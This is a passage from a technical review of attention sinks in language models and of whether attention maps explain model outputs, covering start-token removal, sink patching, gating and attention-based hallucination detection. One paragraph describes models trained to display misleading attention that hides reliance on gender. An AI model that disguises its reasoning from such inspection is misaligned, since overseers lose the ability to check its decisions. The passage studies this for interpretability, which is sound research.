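The simplest way to remove the sink is to leave the start token out of the input. Barbero and colleagues tried this on small models (about 120 million parameters) that they trained themselves, so they knew how the start token appeared in each model's training data. On 100 held-out texts, they measured the prediction loss and the share of heads with a sink, meaning heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.3.

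| Start token in training | Heads with a sink: token present | Token missing | Loss: token present | Token missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only marks boundaries between documents | 65.10% | 65.15% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Opens each document, and tokens see only their own document | 83.33% | 50.24% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Always first in the input | 90.84% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Always first, and tokens see only it and their own document | 90.56% | 0.00% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

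A loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 when the start token is present. But in a model trained with the start token only at the beginning of each document, removing the token caused a third of all heads to lose their sink and raised the loss by only 0.01. Another model, trained without a start token, had sinks in 28% of its heads and a loss of 2.67, as low as any in the table.

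The difference probably comes from how training inputs began. Barbero and colleagues joined documents together and cut the result into fixed-length pieces, so many inputs started mid-document. If the start token didn't always come first, a model had to learn to use whatever token did as its sink. Models that always saw the start token first never learned this, so they form no sink when it is removed.

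The rise to 7.56 may not be due to the loss of the sink alone. A model trained only on inputs with the start token may also depend on it for other things, and an input without it is unlike the training data. Keeping the token but blocking attention to it would be a cleaner test, although when 木谷 and colleagues did this in Llama-3.2-3B, the sink moved to the second token.

Barbero and colleagues also removed the start token from Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. Without the start token, the change altered the vectors of other tokens much more, and the attention maps became smoother. On prompts that asked for sums of numbers, removing the start token also left the tokens' final vectors closer to their average, and this difference grew with prompt length. These results show more mixing, as the over-mixing account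 predicts, but they don't show whether the answers got worse, because the paper reports no task scores for Gemma in this test.

Dropping the first tokens from the cache also removes the sink, and it broke text generation in Xiao and colleagues' streaming models. Only new tokens lack a sink, because the model computed the remaining cached tokens before the first ones were dropped. If a head would have given 0.90 of its attention to the missing token, every other weight in the row becomes ten times as large.

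### Removing what the sink adds but keeping its attention

Leaving out the start token therefore removes whatever the head copied from that token and redistributes its attention to the other tokens. In the "red car" example where the start token has 0.90 of the attention, the head's output is 0.365. Deleting only the start token's contribution lowers the output to 0.32, whereas removing the token altogether raises it to 3.2.

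大橋, 木谷 and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these effects separately in *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, a Japanese conference paper that was not peer reviewed. They ran five models with the attention weights computed as usual, but subtracted the vector that the start token contributes to the output of the attention heads. In a second version, called Static Sink Patching, they replaced this vector with a constant, its average in the same layer over 100 other texts. The table shows the change in perplexity.

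| Model | Unmodified perplexity | Constant in all layers | Constant in first 30% of layers | Deleted in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.94 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +2.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.00 | +0.28 | +0.28 | +1.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.44 | +7.31 | +6.19 | +4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.69 | +1.31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | +6.81 | +10.56 | +58.19 |

In Mistral and Llama-2, replacing the sink's contribution with a constant vector preserves nearly all of its effect, while deleting the contribution is noticeably worse. The sink in these models therefore acts partly as a bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds at every position. In most layers of the five models, the start token's contribution is 20% to 50% as long as the combined contribution of all other tokens, so the sink is only approximately a no-op.

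The start token's value is fixed, so its contribution can vary only through the attention weights. Replacing that contribution with a constant therefore tests whether it matters how much of the value each token receives. It seems to matter a great deal in the two Qwen models, where using a constant does more harm than deleting the contribution. 大橋 and colleagues had expected constants to work in models without explicit bias terms in their attention layers, but Qwen3 has no such terms, and they leave the result as an open question.

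The method may be part of the explanation. The formula replaces the contribution at every position, including the start token's own, where the attention weight is always 1. The start token then receives an average taken almost entirely from other positions, in the early layers where its massive activations may still be forming. Consistent with this, most of the harm in both Qwen models comes from the early layers. Repeating the experiment without editing the start token's position would show whether this is the cause.

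Deletion raises the loss by about 0.3 in Mistral and 1.8 in Pythia, compared with 4.9 when Barbero and colleagues removed the whole token from a model that had always seen it. This suggests that the freed attention does more harm than the missing contribution, but the models are too different to be sure from this comparison. A check of sink mass can miss the effect of deletion, because attention weights in the first edited layer are unchanged and those in later layers change only indirectly. Pythia's perplexity still rises nearly sixfold.

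### Damage by approximation

Some interventions disturb the start token without aiming at it. When researchers replace a model's internal states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, they usually judge the autoencoder by its average error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) also measures how the reconstructions affect the model's later predictions. When GPT-4 runs on reconstructions from the paper's largest autoencoder, its loss is what would be expected of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. The same autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the performance lost when the state is set to zero, but zeroing the state is so destructive that even a poor substitute scores well against it.

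An error averaged over positions can hide a problem at the sink. Gao and colleagues used inputs of 64 tokens, so the first position has a weight of only 1/64 in such an average, although many heads may give it most of their attention. A simple check is to replace every position except the first and see how much of the damage disappears.

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, carries a similar risk. Barbero and colleagues cite IntactKV, a 2024 method that improves quantised models by preserving the states of such pivotal tokens.

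### Letting the start token read the prompt

*BOS Summary* keeps the start token in place but changes its content. While the model processes the prompt, the method lifts the causal mask at one layer, only for the start token. The start token's state then contains a mixture of the whole prompt, and all later layers compute its key and value from that state. The model then generates text as usual.

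The new key attracts less attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text, the start token's share fell by 52 percentage points, most of which went to the question and instructions. This did no visible harm to accuracy, which averaged 78.6% on four benchmarks, against 77.3% with the same step-by-step prompt and no intervention. In Llama-3.1-8B the share fell by only 2 points, but the average score on four text benchmarks rose more, from 56.2 to 60.9.

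Part of Llama's gain came from reversing losses caused by the step-by-step prompt. On RACE, a reading test, the prompt had lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 78.6%, and the intervention brought it to 84.0%. On QuAC, a conversational question-answering test, the intervention recovered about two thirds of the loss. The logic and mathematics benchmarks were the only ones where the model clearly did better than with either prompt alone.

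The researchers also selected the layer for each combination of model and benchmark by testing on a tenth of the questions, which would have excluded any layer where the edit does harm. The results therefore show that a model can lose most of its sink without harm, but not that this is usually the case.

It is also unclear why scores rise. The start token could be passing useful information about the prompt to later tokens, or the gain could come from later layers now attending more to the prompt itself. The Llama result favours the first explanation, because so little attention moved. But *BOS Summary* cites OutRo, a related method in which a relaxed mask alone reportedly gave only marginal gains on video and audio questions. To test the first explanation, one could let the start token attend to a different prompt from the one the model has to answer. If the sink weakened just as much and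 scores still rose, the information in the start token could not be the reason.

After this edit, the start token's value differs between inputs, so a single measurement no longer holds for all of them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the start token's state at one layer was enough to pick out the matching input from 500 candidates 97% of the time.

### Small shifts in sink strength

The experiments so far change the sink along with its surroundings. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) tried to shift the sink's strength with a small edit and compared that edit with random ones of the same size. They arranged the states of all tokens after one layer in a table, subtracted the average row, and used a singular value decomposition to split the table into separate directions and measure the variation along each. Their edit changed these amounts but preserved the directions and the total variation.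 They made the edit after the layer had computed its attention, so only later layers could respond.

They used prompts on which sinks formed early or late to learn how to change the amounts. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, they instead used prompts on which sinks were strong or weak. The effect is the difference in later sink strength between making this change and its opposite. It was −0.008 in Qwen2.5 with an edit of 5% of the states' size, −0.015 in GLM-Z1 with 2.5%, and +0.056 in gpt-oss with 2.5%. The gpt-oss effect had the same sign on all 30 new prompts.

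In gpt-oss, the middle 95% of the random control edits had effects between −0.055 and +0.055, so the learned edit only just stands out. A random disturbance of 2.5% can evidently move the sink almost as far as one designed to move it. A steering vector that shifts sink strength by 0.05 may therefore be doing no more than a random vector would.

Yang and Song compared predictions in gpt-oss and found that the edit caused an average KL divergence of 0.011, similar to that of the random edits. This suggests that a modest change in the sink had no special effect on the model's predictions, but they did not measure performance on any task.

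### Sinks in image generators

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) suppressed sinks in an image model, Stable Diffusion 3, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Its tokens can attend in both directions, and the tokens that receive the most attention are hardly ever the first in the sequence. Nearly all belong to the text prompt, but nobody has checked whether they are meaningful words or padding. Wu and Summa found the most attended token for each head at each step and blocked attention to it.

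On 553 prompts, blocking one token per head in a middle layer changed a standard score of how well the picture fits the text by −0.0005 (95% interval −0.0017 to +0.0007). Scores from a model trained to predict human preferences also showed no difference. But the pictures themselves did change, and in a stricter comparison on 64 prompts, blocking the sink changed them about six times as much as blocking a random token did, on a measure of visual difference from the original.

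Wu and Summa conclude that the change is specific to sinks, but their control matches the number of blocked tokens, not the amount of attention removed. The top token in that layer receives about 9.5% of the attention. The sequence has more than 4,200 positions, so an average token receives about 0.02%. Blocking the sink therefore removes several hundred times as much attention as blocking an average token, which might by itself explain a sixfold difference in the pictures.

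Blocking 10 or 50 sinks lowered the predicted preference more than blocking as many random tokens, but the fit to the text still did not change. Whether the sink appears necessary therefore depends on the measure. The study provides little evidence about start tokens in language models, where the causal mask gives the first position a special status. Wu and Summa note that Ran-Milo's proof of necessity concerns tasks on which a head must sometimes output nothing, and that generating pictures may not be such a task.

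### Models that can leave attention unused

Some researchers have given heads another way to stay idle by changing the rule that attention weights sum to 1, or by adding a gate.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every connection between two tokens in GPT-2 small. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and it multiplies the attention weight after the softmax:

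$$\tilde a_{ij} = g_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

The remaining weights can now sum to less than 1, or even to 0. Draye and colleagues then trained the model for another 1.2 million steps to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a target of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model.

Only 0.22% of the attention connections stayed open in the sparse model. The causal mask allows 2,080 connections in a 64-token text, so about five stayed open per head. In the original GPT-2, attention to the start token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse model, it appears mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on (counting from 0). The sparse model predicts text about as well as the original, even though the sink has almost gone.

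The softmax can still favour the start token when this happens. Suppose a head of width one has query-key products of −6 for the start token and −9 for each of two words. The softmax gives them weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, but each gate has less than a 0.3% chance of being open. The head is therefore idle, but its weights show a strong sink if recorded before the gates are applied and no sink if recorded afterwards.

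The sparse model keeps the original model's loss, but information takes a largely new route through it, so it is not simply the original with unimportant connections removed. When Draye and colleagues ranked the heads that matter for the name task and the year task, the two models shared 40% to 50% of their top heads. The connections that stayed open matched the strongest ones in the original heads in only 5% to 10% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random.

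Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025, puts the gate on a head's output instead. In its simplest form, the head computes a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 from the state of the token that is reading, and multiplies its output by it:

$$\text{output}_i = g_i \Big(\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Each row of weights still sums to 1, but the head can stay idle by making $g_i$ small. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use gates of this kind. In Fesser and colleagues' vision transformer, gating removed the no-op sinks but increased the broadcast sinks, which is a reason to be cautious about what these gates achieve.

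The gpt-oss models have a learned sink term. Each head has an extra number $b$, fixed after training, which enters the softmax as if it were the score of one more token:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

This imaginary token has no value vector, so the attention it receives adds nothing to the output. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the first "red car" example and $b = 4$, the weights are 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015, and the remaining 0.831 goes to the learned term.

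### Measuring the sink in such models

In a head with a learned sink term, the sink mass is the weight on the start token plus the share that the learned term absorbs, $1-\sum_j a_{ij}$. Software that rescales each row to sum to 1 would erase the learned term's share, and a test that rows sum to 1 would fail even though nothing is wrong.

Adding the same constant to every score now also has an effect, because $b$ stays fixed. If an intervention raises all three scores in the example by 1, the share of attention on real tokens rises from 0.169 to 0.356, and the head's output roughly doubles in size. The same change would have no effect in an ordinary head. The content attention is identical before and after, so comparing only the ratios between tokens would miss the change.

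With gated attention, the map alone cannot show whether a head is active. A head might spread its attention over many words while its gate is nearly closed. If the gate is a single number and the sink has a value near zero, a useful quantity is

$$c_i = g_i\,(1-s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the sink mass including any learned term. This is the share of a full reading of the content that reaches the output. An ordinary head with a sink mass of 0.91 and a gated head with a sink mass of 0.10 and a gate of 0.10 both have $c = 0.09$. Where each coordinate has its own gate, there is no such shortcut, and one has to compare the outputs themselves.

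Some recent models also restrict which tokens a layer can see. Yang and Song point out that gpt-oss alternates between full-attention layers and sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to those just before it. Once the first token has left the window, its weight is zero by design, so they measured the sink only in the full-attention layers. The first position still receives attention there, so the learned term has not completely replaced it as a sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports a similar result for its own model.

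In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of 64 layers have full attention, and even among these the presence of a sink varies by layer and prompt. Yang and Song count a sink as present when at least half of a layer's heads give the first position more than 0.3 of their attention. By this standard, 11 of 50 prompts had a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. In such a model, a missing sink at one layer is normal and is not evidence of damage.

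### When losing the sink does harm

Removing the sink all at once did the most harm to the model that had always seen a start token and had no other way to keep its heads idle. Removing the start token did almost no harm to models that had learned to use any first token as a sink or had been trained with gates. The harm depends less on how much sink mass disappears than on whether the model has learned to work without it.

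Qwen3-VL-8B does not fit this pattern neatly, because it lost much of its sink without any retraining. The careful choice of layer may explain that, or many of its heads may be able to attend to a little more of the question without harm, even when they would normally be idle. However, the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests. Sok and colleagues pruned heads with strong sinks and found that heads that look dispensable on such tests can still matter when a model has to write out an answer.

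The harm also depends on what the sink was doing. If it kept heads idle, losing it makes them write too much. If it supplied a constant, as it seems to in Mistral and Llama-2, later layers miss that constant. These faults need different repairs, which makes it possible to tell them apart in a model where an intervention has lowered the sink mass:

1. Add the start token's usual contribution back as a constant and leave the new attention weights alone. If performance recovers, the model was missing the constant.
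2. Otherwise, rescale each row of weights so that the start token regains its former share and the other tokens keep their new ratios. If performance recovers now, the heads were writing too much.
3. If neither step helps, the weaker sink probably accompanied the damage without causing it.

Nobody has yet run this comparison on the pruned GPT-2 models. In the model that preferred the wrong name, restoring the sink would not change which of the two names the Name Movers favour, so the model would probably still get the answer wrong.

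## Whether attention maps explain what a model does

An attention map alone cannot show whether a weaker sink is harming a model, so researchers test this by changing the attention weights and then measuring performance. Many papers nevertheless highlight the words with the largest attention weights and present them as the reasons for the model's output. Researchers have disputed this practice since 2019.

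### Two maps for one film review

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested models simpler than today's language models. Most used a BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that read a text word by word, one forwards and one backwards, and produce a state for each word. A single attention layer averaged these states, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction. The models classified texts, answered questions about passages, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

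If attention explains predictions, words with large attention weights should also score highly on other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace tested this with two such measures. The gradient estimates how the prediction responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and measures how much the prediction changes. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows averages for some of their tasks, giving a range where the two classes differ.

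| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Encoder that doesn't mix words: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence sentiment (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Two-fact puzzles (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

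Jain and Wallace's second test looked for different attention weights that give the same prediction. In one example, a BiLSTM gave a film review a score of 0.01, where 1 means positive. Its attention concentrated on "waste" in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found other weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same score. Someone who saw only the second map would attribute the score to "was", and they argue that the two words cannot both be responsible. Shuffling the original weights at random also changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

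Scores this close to zero, however, change little when the log-odds change. A rise from 0.010 to 0.016 corresponds to an increase of about 0.5 in the log-odds, and the same increase would move a score of 0.50 to 0.62. The shuffled weights may therefore have affected the model more than the small rise in score suggests.

The last column of the table suggests why the BiLSTM's maps do badly. Attention agrees much better with the gradient in the simpler encoder, where each state depends on only one word. A BiLSTM's state at "was" can also contain information about "waste", so moving attention weight from "waste" to "was" may lose little information.

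### The reply, and four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion from the second test. In a trained model, one component computes the attention weights, and the other layers learn to work with it. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each input, so no model had produced those weights. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so it is unsurprising that many ways of averaging their states lead to the same single score. Wiegreffe and Pinter also regard attention as one possible explanation of a prediction, and other explanations need not rule it out.

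They proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers with two classes:

1. Give every word the same weight and retrain. If the model does as well as before, it didn't need attention, and altering its attention proves little.
2. Train the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention maps vary anyway.
3. Train a second model, the adversary, to match the first model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This adversary has to work for all inputs.
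4. Give the attention weights to a small network (an MLP) that sees each word in isolation, and train it to classify the text using those weights.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with how often its positive predictions are right. In the Diabetes and Anemia tasks, the classifier labels hospital records.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
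|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| MLP, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| MLP, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| MLP, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| MLP, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, equal attention weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks on the grounds that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The repeated training runs gave similar attention maps on SST. On Diabetes, the maps for negative cases varied so much between runs that Jain and Wallace's altered maps no longer looked unusual. The adversarial models learned different attention, but their maps were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found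 for each input separately.

In the fourth test, the BiLSTM's weights helped the MLP on every task, so they carry some information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse on three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a reason not to treat the adversary's maps as equally good explanations. But on Anemia, the adversary's weights were just as useful as the original ones.

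The fourth test is also limited because it measures how well a map identifies important words, which differs from how well the map describes the model that produced it. The adversary is a BiLSTM, so it can move information about "waste" to the position of "was" and read it there, while the MLP receives only the word "was". The adversary's map might then show correctly where the adversary reads and still be a poor guide to the important words.

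Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that researchers can train models to display misleading attention. Suppose a model screens job applications, and its developers penalise any attention to words that reveal gender. The model could copy that information to a neighbouring word and attend to that word instead. Its maps would look unbiased even though its decisions still depended on gender. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. The screening model's maps would be plausible but unfaithful.

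### Removing the words with the most weight

A more direct test is to remove words and see whether the model's decision changes. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this with trained text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They removed words in order of supposed importance, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. Fewer removals meant a better ranking. Ranking words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient worked better than ranking by weight alone.

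For example, suppose a classifier multiplies each word's attention weight by how strongly the word's state favours "positive", adds up the results, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their states favour "positive" by −0.1, −0.2 and 2. Their contributions are −0.06, −0.06 and 0.20, so the total is 0.08 and the answer is "positive". Removing the third word, which has the smallest weight, changes the answer, but removing the words with the largest weights first leaves it "positive" as long as any word is left.

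Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of parts of the input but is not a reliable indicator of it. Multiplying the attention weight by the gradient helps because the weight alone doesn't account for what the rest of the model does with each state.

### Why a late position is more than its word

In a transformer's first layer, each position holds little besides its own token, so attention to a position is attention to that token. In later layers, the residual stream at each position can also hold information that earlier heads added from other positions. Suppose an early head copies "not" to the position of "good" in "not good", and a head in layer 20 then gives that position an attention weight of 0.9. The attention map highlights "good", but the head may be reading the negation.

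The induction heads in GPT-2's name circuit attend to "went", but only to read the record stored there that "John" came just before it. An attention map highlighting "went" would therefore be misleading about what these heads do. This problem doesn't arise with the start token in causal models, because its position never contains anything from the rest of the text.

Mixing between positions was a problem in the 2019 models, and it is probably worse in current ones because it happens again in every layer. The correlations in Jain and Wallace's table don't carry over, because in their models everything had to pass through one attention layer to reach the output. A current language model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and the residual stream carries each position's state past all of them. Altering one head's weights may change little simply because other components do the same work. Wiegreffe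 and Pinter's first test is still useful in a modified form, which is to replace a head's weights with equal ones and check whether the model's output changes at all before interpreting the head's map.

### Different weights with the same output

As Brunner and colleagues showed, different attention weights can give the same output when the input is long enough. Counting equations explains why. Suppose one changes each weight $a_j$ by some amount $\delta_j$. The row still sums to 1 and gives the same output if

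$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$$

The first condition is one equation, and the second is $d$ equations, one for each coordinate of the value vectors. Together they give $d+1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, one unknown per token, so a nonzero solution exists whenever $n$ is at least $d+2$. Softmax weights are always positive, and adding a small enough multiple of this solution keeps them positive.

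For example, a head of width two reads a start token with value (0, 0), "dull" with value (2, 0) and "slow" with value (0, 2). An earlier layer has copied half of each word's information to the position of "film", so the value there is (1, 1).

| | Start token | "dull" | "slow" | "film" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Pattern 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | (0.6, 0.6) |

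Every later component receives the same vector with both patterns, even though the total variation distance between them is 0.30 and the second seems to show that the head relies mainly on "film".

Brunner and colleagues proposed a remedy that *Order in the Court* (2021) lists among the improvements to raw attention weights. It removes the part of a row that lies in the null space, the directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. If one ignores the requirement that weights sum to 1, the example has two such directions: (1, 0, 0, 0), because the start token's value is zero, and (0, −1, −1, 2). Subtracting each pattern's projection onto them leaves (0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) in both cases. Weighting by the length of the value vectors would also remove the start token, but it would still rank "film" differently in the two patterns.

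Of all the rows of numbers that give the observed output, the remedy picks the one with the smallest norm. This choice is a convention, so it doesn't show which word the head used. The remedy could still prevent false alarms when comparing two runs that have the same values. If the intervention has changed the values, the directions that don't affect the output have changed too, and comparing the outputs directly is simpler.

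### Predicting errors from attention

Attention can also be useful without explaining anything, if it helps predict when a model is wrong. To detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each head's attention is from uniform. With $T$ tokens in the context, this is

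$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \ln T - H(p)$$

Averaging over the answer's tokens gives one number per head. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is correct, with a penalty that sets the weights of most heads to zero.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

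| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These results come from answers that were not used to train the regression. The TruthfulQA scores are less certain than the others because they rest on only 216 examples. On TriviaQA, the lengths of the prompt and the answer predicted correctness poorly or not at all, so length does not explain the results there. With Llama on TriviaQA, attention did about as well as another study's hidden-state classifier, which scored 0.850.

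The meaning of the attention numbers is less clear. The paper suggests that false answers arise when attention concentrates on misleading tokens, but also that attention is nearly uniform when the model lacks knowledge. A regression can give each head a positive or negative coefficient, so it could predict well in either case. Like entropy, divergence from uniform also combines the sink with the other tokens. If a head has 100 tokens in its context, puts 0.90 of its attention on the sink and spreads the rest evenly, its divergence is 3.82 nats. If the sink's share falls to 0.80, the divergence falls to 3.19, although the head still weights the other 99 tokens equally. Good predictions might therefore come from how idle the heads are rather than from which tokens they attend to.

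In another test, van Dijk removed the 50 most heavily weighted heads from the regression, and the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. Many heads evidently carry overlapping information about correctness. The language model still ran with all its heads, so the test doesn't show which ones it needs to answer.

Averaging over heads can hide such signals. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word, and found that attention from the point of decision looked almost the same whether the model obeyed or not. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strong, the word's mention in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These figures are averages over all heads, so opposite differences in individual heads could cancel out. The experiment therefore shows that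 average attention doesn't separate these outcomes, while van Dijk's regression used data from each head.

### From predicting errors to removing heads

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) removed the attention heads that had helped predict errors. They studied StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on ten kinds of completion in Java files, such as a missing variable name or the end of a line.

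They treated each attention map as an image and trained a vision model to fill in hidden parts of it. They had to take the logarithm of the weights for this to work, because a few very large weights otherwise dominated. They then sorted each head's maps into groups of similar images, and a classifier used the groups from all heads to predict whether the completion was correct. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The classifier reached 55% to 60% accuracy for variable names and text strings, and just over 70% for line endings in the largest model.

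For the removal test, Katzy and colleagues ranked heads by how far their maps moved the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". They then set the contributions of the highest- or lowest-ranked heads to zero, on 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Removing a few heads increased the number of correct completions by at most 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000, for line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model. Every completion became wrong if too many heads were removed. For line endings in the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, this happened after removing 400 from one end of the ranking or 200 from the other.

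Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline, so the ranking did find heads that matter. But removing heads helped at both ends of the ranking. If the maps showed which heads cause mistakes, removing the heads linked to mistakes should help and removing those linked to correct completions should hurt. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they did not test this.

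The 13.6% also depends on the even split between right and wrong completions. Suppose the removal fixed 371 of the 1,000 errors and spoiled 100 of the 1,000 correct completions, a net gain of 271. If the model were normally right 80% of the time, 2,000 completions would contain 400 errors. At the same rates, the removal would fix about 148 of them and spoil 160 correct completions, so accuracy would fall slightly.

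### Heads that route information and heads that matter

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the attention heads that appear to route information with the heads whose removal affects the model. They trained transformers with 416 million parameters and 1,024 attention heads each to choose the next step in short logical proofs. One transformer was dense, meaning all its weights could be nonzero, while another had to have 75% of its weights at zero.

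For each of nine tasks, they extracted a circuit and gave each head a routing score, which is the number of the circuit's connections that pass through that head. The score does not measure the size of the head's attention weights. They then checked how many of the ten heads with the highest routing scores were among the 100 heads with the largest effect on the model's loss. They measured this effect by replacing each head's output with its average output or with its output on a different prompt.

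| How they measured the effect | Dense model | Sparse model | Expected from random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the output with its average | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 8.8 of 90 |
| Patching in the output from another prompt | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 8.8 of 90 |

Heads with high routing scores are three to five times as likely as random heads to be in the top tenth by effect, but between half and two thirds of them still fall outside it. Someone who chose which heads to monitor by routing score would therefore spend much of their effort on heads that the model can easily do without, at least one at a time. Removing heads one at a time is also an imperfect test, because self-repair can hide the importance of a head that has a backup.

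Another weakness of the routing score is that many heads tie. When Sheng and Fu broke ties by the heads' order in the model, the ten highest-scoring heads in the dense and sparse models overlapped strongly (0.67, where 1 means identical sets). When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, so the apparent agreement came mostly from the tie-breaking rule. In a separate pair of models, the overlap between the ten heads with the largest effects was 0.006, which amounts to one shared head in one of the nine tasks.

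Khan and colleagues' blocking experiment had shown a similar gap for the actual attention weights of individual heads.

### A message that receives attention without effect

In a small study, *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) examined whether the attention a text receives predicts its influence. They gave Qwen3.5-4B tasks that required a command-line tool, which always failed. After at least five failed attempts, they inserted a message into the conversation. Some messages were technical, others were reassuring and told the model that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop, and one contained the words of a reassuring message in random order. The table shows how much attention each message received from the model's last 50 tokens and how often the model gave up on the task.

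| Message | Length in words | Share of attention | Tasks given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, shuffled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The shuffled message received the most attention and had no effect on how often the model gave up. The message that worked received less.

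The attention figures cover the 36 tasks in which the model got far enough to receive a message under all five conditions. That is enough to establish the order of the messages, because the attention to each varied little between tasks (a standard deviation of about 0.01) and the smallest gap between neighbouring messages in the reassuring group is 0.039. The behavioural result is less certain. The difference between 36% and 14% is 18 of 50 tasks against 7, which is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

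Five messages are too few to show whether attention and influence are unrelated in general, and this is a greater limitation than the number of tasks. Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention figures to how surprising the wording is, but for the four unshuffled messages this order also matches the order of their lengths exactly, and a longer message has more tokens to attend to. Only the comparison between the shuffled and the original message avoids this problem, because both contain the same words.

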